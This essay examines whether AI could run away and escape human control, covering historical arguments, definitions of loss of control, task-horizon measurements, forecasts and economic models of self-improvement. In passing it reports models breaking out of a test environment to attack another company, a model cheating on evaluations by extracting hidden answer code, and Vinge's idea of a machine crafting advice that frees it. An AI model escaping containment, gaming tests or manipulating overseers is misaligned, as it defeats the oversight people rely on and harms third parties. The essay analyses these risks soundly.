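# Could AI reach a runaway point where a self-aware machine escapes human control?

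## What the claim says and the questions inside it

One long-standing prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is roughly that machines will become better than people at designing machines, then improve themselves faster and faster until, at some point, they become self-aware and nobody can control them any longer. Writers, mathematicians and film-makers have told versions of this story since the nineteenth century. Governments now deal with part of it under the name "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) traces the term through a California statute, a bill in the United States Senate and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

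The prediction reads as one claim. It contains at least five, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the others.

### How present-day AI works

The programs at issue are models, which are large networks of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. The network works through examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. Language models train mostly by predicting the next piece of a text.

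The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for use. One method is reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't.

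Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. It requires chips, buildings and electricity, and it is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute therefore matters to arguments about runaway AI because the need for it might slow improvement, and because an escaped model would have to find it somewhere.

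An agent is a model that uses tools such as code and the internet to complete a task over many steps. Developers build software around the model that lets it plan, act, read the result and choose its next action. An agent asked to fix a faulty program can open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail, whereas a chatbot would only write advice. The agent's mistakes can therefore affect the program directly.

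Much of the worry starts from how developers make these systems. They choose the data and the rewards but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so a model can turn out misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Building models is also intellectual work that people do mostly at a computer, and models can learn to do it too.

### Where the idea came from

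In the oldest well-known version of the claim, people lose control gradually rather than in a runaway. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, selected for their usefulness to people as animals are selected by nature. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, and he expected the change to take ages. The machines would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to repair them and build their offspring. Butler ended by proposing that every machine be destroyed, and said that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. The letter is satirical, but the mechanism it describes is serious. People come to depend on one useful machine after another,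 and can lose control without being attacked.

Alan Turing added machines that learn. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) imagined a schoolmaster teaching a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, a method close to reinforcement learning. In time, the machine might store a record of its own states and so begin to remember its earlier thoughts. Once the method had started, Turing said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could improve one another's thinking. He concluded that "at some stage therefore" people should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter. But he did not explain how they would do this or why they would try. In another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he considered cutting the power at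 strategic moments, and thought that people would feel humbled even if it worked.

The idea of a runaway came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

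Good was more hopeful than that passage alone may suggest. His opening sentence says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though a book extract on Gizmodo remarks that later writers almost always leave this sentence out. He hoped the machines would solve the problems that "microbes and men" had made, but allowed that they might make the human race redundant. The value of the first one would be enormous, he said, "although the sign is uncertain". He wrongly thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. His guess about the design, a very large artificial neural network that learns by positive and negative reinforcement, has held up much better. The missed date counts against him as a forecaster but does little to weaken his argument, which contains no date.

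The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the runaway to machines waking up. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers that are "awake" and large networks that might "wake up". He wrote that a runaway "beyond any hope of control" would follow, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

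Vinge gave two reasons why people could not control such a machine. First, if it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would fit a year of thought into about half a minute of their time. It would have ample time to work out helpful-looking advice that happened to set it free. Second, built-in rules strict enough to make it safe would leave it weaker than rival machines without them, and competition would favour the rivals. These arguments depend on speed and competition, not on whether the machine is awake. Yet when Vinge described a future in which the singularity fails to arrive, he wrote that nothing would ever "wake up" and that there would be no runaway, as though these were a single event.

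Films made this combination of ideas familiar. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, and the computer in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) turns on its crew when they plan to disconnect it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military network learns at a geometric rate, becomes self-aware at a specified time, resists attempts to switch it off and starts a nuclear war. The same order of events appears in serious journalism. In Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* (2010), the game designer Will Wright expects machines to become self-aware and then improve themselves, perhaps producing new generations only hours apart. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord replies in the same article that a properly programmed machine will not acquire "some supernatural power". Wright's order assumes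 that a machine must understand its own existence before it can improve its own design, but a system can work on its design as it would on any other piece of engineering.

### Five questions in one claim

Taken apart, the claim asks the following.

1. Will machines surpass people? In its strong form this is a question about superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Consciousness is no part of the definition.
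2. Will their improvement run away? Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. That can happen with each round bringing less than the one before. The runaway point comes only when each improvement speeds up the next enough for progress to keep accelerating without added human effort. If the acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion.
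3. Will they become self-aware, and would it matter? The word can mean having experiences, or it can mean having usable knowledge of what one is and what situation one is in.
4. Would a capable machine escape control?
5. Could machines overpower people, who would be resisting with everything they have?

A machine can surpass people without any runaway. AI might improve for forty years at the pace human researchers can manage, while companies and ministries hand it one decision after another because it decides better than their staff. No single month would look like an explosion, yet by the end people may still find that they cannot take back control of those decisions. Butler described nearly the same outcome in his letter.

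A runaway could also start before superintelligence exists. Models would need to be good at AI research, but they could still be mediocre at most other occupations. Superintelligence would then be a result of the runaway, if it lasted long enough.

A runaway could also happen under human control. In one laboratory, for example, automated research might do ten years' work in one while the staff could still inspect each new model, pause the work or go back to an earlier version. This would be Good's docile machine. Whoever commanded the laboratory would hold a worrying amount of power, but that danger would come from people. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer on recursive self-improvement for the news site Axios, also says that crossing the threshold is not a danger by itself, and that researchers fear crossing it without human control.

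Neither a runaway nor a loss of control implies the other, but a reason to think a runaway is more likely is also a reason to think a loss of control is more likely, because faster AI progress leaves less time for safety testing. A test that takes three months is useful when new models arrive once a year, but close to useless when they arrive every week.

The whole sequence may happen without awareness, in the sense of having experiences. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, yet hardly anyone thinks they experience anything. A machine might also be conscious but weak, obedient and harmless. It would raise the different problem of how people ought to treat it, and Good had already asked whether a machine could feel pain.

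Overpowering people demands the most of a machine, and it could happen in two ways. A system might escape control and then win a conflict with people, or people might give it so much authority over armies, power grids and money that no conflict takes place. If every laboratory could contain its models, that would prevent only the first.

### Three things people call "escape"

The mildest kind of escape is leaving a test environment. Developers test risky abilities on a closed-off set of computers, and an agent may find a way out. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI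 disclosed the cause on 21 July 2026. The breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, though Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) presents the episode as something once seen only in science fiction. That is a fair description of the break-in, but a developer can still shut down an agent that attacks a distant company if the agent's weights stay on the developer's own machines.

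It is a much bigger step for a model to keep operating beyond its owners' reach. It would have to copy its weights to computers that its owners do not control, or steal or pay for computing power, and then keep running after people began to look for it. A program does not need great intelligence to persist like this. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that appeared in 2008, spread to millions of computers, and security firms were still finding it a decade later. But a worm can run unnoticed on an office laptop, while a leading AI model needs specialised chips that somebody owns and pays to power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, autonomous replication and strategic deception among the abilities that researchers fear, and finds the evidence on them scattered and unevenly evaluated.

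For the old prediction to come true, an AI must become impossible for anyone to stop, not only its owners. Loss of control, in the strict sense, means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system, or could do so only at extreme cost. A model that has escaped onto stolen servers does not meet this definition if the police and the server companies can still find it and turn it off.

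Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by harm instead of by where the system is. They rated twelve scenarios from the literature on how severe the damage is and how hard it is to interrupt, then used the results to define three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty and sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. Classifications by harm and by location don't always match. A model hidden on a forgotten server may harm nobody, while a malfunctioning one still running where it was installed in a power station could do great damage.

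Official definitions vary too. The Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so the July breach was a loss of control under the bill's wording. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, uses the term only when there is "no clear path to regaining control", and a break-in with limited consequences falls well short of that.

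## How to judge whether machines will surpass people

The usual reason for expecting machines to surpass people is that machines keep getting better at intellectual work, and it is hard to name anything that would stop them just short of the human level. This reasoning does not depend on a particular technology or date, and philosophers have turned it into arguments whose premises a reader can check separately. Judging whether machines will surpass people soon requires measurements, and the best ones available are easy to misread.

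### The argument from continuing progress

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave the best-known popular version of this argument. He argued that machines will eventually surpass us if three premises are true: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

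The main support for the first premise is that brains are made of ordinary matter and can think about almost anything. People who believe the mind is more than physical will reject the premise, but that doesn't let them avoid the conclusion, because surpassing people only requires better results. A program that finds a better proof than people have found has surpassed them at that task, whatever else it lacks.

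Harris based the second premise on incentives. Intelligence is valuable, people have diseases to cure and economies to run, and he thought that only something like a nuclear war or a global pandemic would make them stop improving intelligent machines. But progress can also stop without a catastrophe. Airliners became faster for decades and then settled a little below the speed of sound. Concorde flew faster but was too expensive to last.

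Machines could keep improving forever without reaching the human level, so Harris's further claim that any progress, however slow, will get us there in the end is strictly false. If the human level is 100 and a machine starts at 50, then gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, it will never get past 90. His argument has to assume that the gains will not shrink like this before machines reach our level, and we can measure whether they are shrinking.

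Speed is the simplest reason to think that people are far from the peak of intelligence. Harris noted that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of good researchers could do some 20,000 years of their work in a week (a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years). Vinge had used the same factor. Present systems have a far smaller advantage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Still, the argument requires only that machines could exceed human ability, and even a tenfold advantage in speed would meet that requirement.

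In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued that intelligence is many different abilities and can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not, and pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He added that every design involves trade-offs, so specialists will outperform a mind that is good at everything.

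Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index, but that single number hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, while Fable leads on software, by 167 to 164. Which model seems more intelligent therefore depends on the skill being compared.

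A machine could surpass people even without an agreed scale. If it did better than the best humans at nearly everything on the list, including proving theorems, diagnosing patients and drafting contracts, nobody would need a formula for weighting the items. Trade-offs between abilities would do little to prevent this, because a general system can call on specialised ones, as a hospital calls on specialists. Kelly's objection is stronger while machines are far ahead at some kinds of work and behind at others. The question of whether AI has surpassed people then has no single answer, and honest people can disagree about it.

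### Chalmers's version

*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, made a more careful argument six years before Harris's talk. Chalmers distinguished three levels: AI as intelligent as an ordinary person, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that the first will arrive before long, the second soon after, and the third soon after that. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

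One of Chalmers's two main reasons for expecting human-level AI starts from the brain. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (copy its workings in a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour), and that a working emulation would be human-level AI. The weak point is the claim that people will eventually be able to do this. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is still not an emulation. But Chalmers used emulation only to show that human-level AI is possible. If emulation could work in principle, so could human-level AI, and engineers can look for an easier way to build it.

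The other reason is evolution. A blind process produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan and can borrow from what evolution made, should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a problem with this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Any creature that can consider the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence of how easy it was to produce intelligence. It shows that producing intelligence is possible, but not that people will do it before long.

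Whether AI can go from human-level to above-human depends on how the first human-level machine is built. People can already make human-level minds by having children, but nobody can extend that method to produce children ten times cleverer. Chalmers argued that AI will come from a method that people can extend, and this argument has held up well. Developers produce better models by training with more compute, more data and better algorithms, and nothing in that procedure requires improvement to stop at the human level. Brain emulation would have been a poorer basis, because someone could copy a brain without understanding how to improve it.

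His last step, to AI far more capable than people, relies on machines that design machines better than people do. It depends on how much progress in AI research speeds up further progress.

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. He listed disasters, such as a war that destroys the chip factories; disinclination, such as people losing interest; and active prevention, such as governments banning the work and enforcing the ban. He also allowed for a shortage of resources. Defeaters are different from objections to the argument's premises. Someone who says that intelligence has a ceiling just above Einstein's level rejects the argument, but someone campaigning for a worldwide ban may accept it and want the ban to be the defeater.

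The qualification makes the argument easier to accept but less informative. Chalmers's timescale has the same effect, since he took "before long" to mean within centuries. Harris gives no timescale. A person can accept every premise of both versions and consistently expect superintelligence in 2030 or in 2300. To judge whether it will come soon, we also need to know how far machines are from the human level and how fast they are closing the gap.

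### Measuring the distance by task length

METR measures both with one quantity, the time a skilled person needs for the hardest tasks that a model can complete. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a large set of tasks, and records how long the successful ones take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. Longer tasks defeat them more often, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success has the form

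1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the chance is exactly one half. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. With β equal to 1 it would be a quarter of h.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. The agent does not have a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

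Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the length of tasks that three of the company's models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time is the number of months that passed divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. Going from 4 minutes to 90 is a factor of 22.5, or about 4.5 doublings, so task length doubled every 2.7 months in the first year. Going from 90 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 8, or three doublings, so it doubled every four months in the second. Over both years, it doubled every 3.2 months on average.

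The apparent slowdown is probably not real. METR's first estimate for Sonnet 3.7 was nearer 50 minutes, and using that figure makes the doubling times for the two years almost equal, at 3.3 and 3.1 months. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a machine rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Much of the progress in Anthropic's first year was in this easier range. Beyond half an hour the relation is close to a straight line, so the second year is the better guide.

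In a 2025 LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An extrapolation could plausibly use either the slower historical rate or the faster recent one.

To reach a working month of 160 hours, task length would have to grow from 12 hours by a factor of 13.3, or 3.7 doublings. This would take about 15 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 26 if each takes seven. Counting from March 2026, a model would reach month-long tasks around June 2027 or May 2028.

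The starting point is less certain than the rates. Few of the tasks were long enough to test Opus 4.6 properly, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval for its horizon that runs from 5.3 hours to 66. The range in the answer is correspondingly wide:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 7 months |
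|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 20 | 34 |
| 12 hours | 15 | 26 |
| 66 hours | 5 | 9 |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, and an error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On an exponential trend, that is only 1.2 doublings. At four months a doubling, it would move the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months.

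In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too low, and she was right. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. The old set had become unreliable above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

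A working week is about 40 hours. Eight months of growth from 12 hours would give 48 hours at the fast rate and 27 at the slow one, so the result is between the two but closer to the fast one. Two more doublings, which would take just over seven months at the latest rate, would reach a working month. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because few people can be paid to spend several weeks on a test.

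### What the measure leaves out

METR warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean an AI agent can do a day's work. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can mark. The people who set the human times were as new to each task as a contractor on the first day, and an employee who already knows the project would be quicker. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when a person judges the whole result instead of a program running tests on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises readers who still treat the chart as a forecast of when office work will end.

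Cheating is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, which made its ability hard to measure.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the chart is misleading by a much larger margin. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on work their own staff had given to models. At 80% reliability, the models could do tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

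A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would trail the chart by about 20 months. That delay makes forecasting harder but would not prevent machines from surpassing people. Naam's other finding is more damaging to the forecasts, because it suggests that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated length. If so, the delay is growing, and forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of months. His comparison has weaknesses. He had to convert scores on Epoch's general index into task lengths, staff may sometimes ask for impossible things, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not released comparable data. These problems could plausibly explain a factor of a few, but they are less likely to explain the full factor of 33, especially since OpenAI has said that its models do worse on its employees'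 tasks than on METR's original ones.

### How things stood in late 2026

Machines have already done mathematics that almost nobody can do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). On 4 December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a proof-checking program has confirmed the main result.

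These cases are not isolated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the count does not support the suspicion that AI is only good at finding counterexamples.

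François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a particular task is not the same as intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this definition, a chess program that has played millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon. Chollet accompanied the definition with ARC, a test made of small puzzles that people find easy and that memorised knowledge does little to solve.

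The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in simple game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Some months later, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name had scored 99.9%. The model also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, which is more relevant to Chollet's point because a fast learner would be expected to need few actions. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%.

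Both of these scores came from a setup that OpenAI had adapted to its own models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. The software company MindStudio explains that the adapted setup lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's products may well do the same in ordinary use. This seems a fair way to find out what a model can do, but the scores can't be fairly compared with those of older models tested without the help. Even 70% is a very large rise from 1% in eight months. ARC Prize has rightly cautioned that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, but each earlier version of the test was also expected to take longer to beat than it did.

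Compared with these results, the models have done surprisingly poorly at ordinary office work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six leading models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR got a similar result when it asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use. Its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

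The same kind of system can settle a famous conjecture and fail to plan a usable experiment, most likely because of how it is trained. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day. It may take months to find out whether a research plan was wise, and even then experts disagree. So the models have had far more practice at proofs and programming than at planning research. But the gap can change. A year earlier, METR's staff had rated every model's test designs "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

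### Whether progress could stall

An exponential curve and the first half of an S-curve look alike, so a record of steady doubling can't rule out a later slowdown. METR declined to fit an S-curve to its data because tiny changes in the early points would give wildly different ceilings. In its essay, Anthropic writes that progress might slow because the judgement that makes a great researcher may not emerge from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity may run short. The company considers this unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off so far. Anthropic sells the models, so its confidence should not count for much on its own, but outside evidence supports the same view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have lately advanced about twice as fast as they did before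 October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Some of the recent speed may still be temporary. Developers have been moving a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, but that share can't exceed 100%, and once it stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. A return to the old seven-month doubling time would be unsurprising. It would delay month-long tasks by about seven months, because the two doublings still needed would take 14 months instead of a little over seven.

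Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the more basic objection that language models are the wrong kind of machine. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a system needs an internal model of how the world works so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He has also argued that producing text one piece at a time cannot stay reliable. If each step has a small chance e of going wrong, then n steps all go right with probability (1 − e)^n. With one error per thousand steps, a thousand-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, and a ten-thousand-step task almost never succeeds.

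The arithmetic is right if errors are never corrected, but an agent can run its program, see it fail and repair it. METR attributed the growth in task length largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and tasks that take people a week would be out of reach if errors simply piled up. This is strong evidence against the argument about errors, but weaker evidence against the point about world models, because software gives an agent quick and clear feedback that a hospital ward or a building site does not. LeCun does expect machines to surpass people eventually, but he disagrees about how and when.

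### Comparing the forecasts

Published forecasts seem to disagree by decades. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median forecast in an outside panel was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests).

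The forecasts differ mostly because they were for different milestones. Legg's Minimal AGI is roughly a machine that can do the kinds of intellectual task that people typically can. The panel's milestone was harder to reach, because AI would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI reaches it only when it has done this in the last of those occupations. If machines beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 but not nine in ten diplomats until 2050, the date is 2050 at the earliest. Even this milestone falls short of superintelligence, which would have to be far better than the best people.

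The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and whose median is 2050 if it does, gives only a 40% chance of it arriving by 2050. But the institute polled its panel in April and May, before almost all of the year's mathematical results and before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3. Cotra's experience over two months suggests that forecasts this old are already out of date, and that their dates are probably too late.

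Legg's forecast has the opposite weakness. He co-founded one of the companies trying to build what he forecasts, and the word "typical" leaves a lot of room for argument about whether it has arrived. A reader who wants one date first needs to choose a milestone. Machines have already passed most professionals at work that a computer can mark, and may well pass nearly all of them by 2028. The evidence on work that depends on judgement covers only a handful of tasks and one year of improvement, which is too little to estimate a doubling time.

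## How to calculate whether self-improvement would run away

Machines that surpass people at AI research would presumably speed it up. Economists have a fairly simple way to calculate whether the research would then keep getting faster. The calculation depends on two numbers, but nobody knows either of them well, and the answer could be yes or no for values consistent with the evidence.

### The gap in Good's argument

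Good made the case for a runaway in a few lines of his 1965 paper. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

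The third step follows from the first two if we add that people designed the machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth step does not follow, because being able to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better the new one will be or how long the work will take. The gains could shrink, which was also the weakness in Harris's argument. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and the later gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Or suppose every gain is 10% but takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements have gone. Progress would never stop, but it would keep slowing down instead of exploding.

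Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that no explosion follows if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds up the loop, so even fully automating AI research would not guarantee one. Chalmers had earlier recognized that the argument needed another premise, and proposed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Because this premise is about quantities, arithmetic can help test it.

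### The standard model

Most recent calculations borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time sometimes do the same thing or get in each other's way, so doubling the staff less than doubles the output. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises output by 52%, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, then each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve falls by 24%.

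With a fixed number of human researchers, growth must slow down, since better software makes the next idea harder to find and does nothing to enlarge the staff. Automated research is different because the software is the staff. A fixed stock of chips, C, running software of efficiency A does the work of C × A researchers. Putting that in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a doubling of efficiency doubles the staff, which raises the pace by 52%, while the harder ideas lower it by 24%. The net effect is a rise of about 15%. The next doubling therefore comes sooner and raises the pace by another 15%. Growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, and slows down whenever β exceeds λ.

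Suppose that efficiency is growing tenfold a year when AI takes over the research. For the pace to rise tenfold, A^0.2 has to reach 10, which requires a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Solving the equation gives the time needed as (1 − 1/10) / (0.2 × ln 10), or 1.95 years. After about two years, then, what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. Other values of λ and β give very different results from the same start:

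| λ | β | Time for a 100,000-fold gain | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 years | 10 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 years | the same |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 19.5 years | a tenth as fast |

If λ and β are swapped, the pace falls by almost half in two years. Changing each exponent by 0.2 is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown, and researchers cannot yet measure either exponent that precisely.

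The starting pace affects how soon things happen but not whether growth accelerates. Tenfold a year is the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. The lowest is 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training at small scale. Starting from threefold, near the middle of the list, the case in the top row would take about four years instead of two to reach a tenfold pace.

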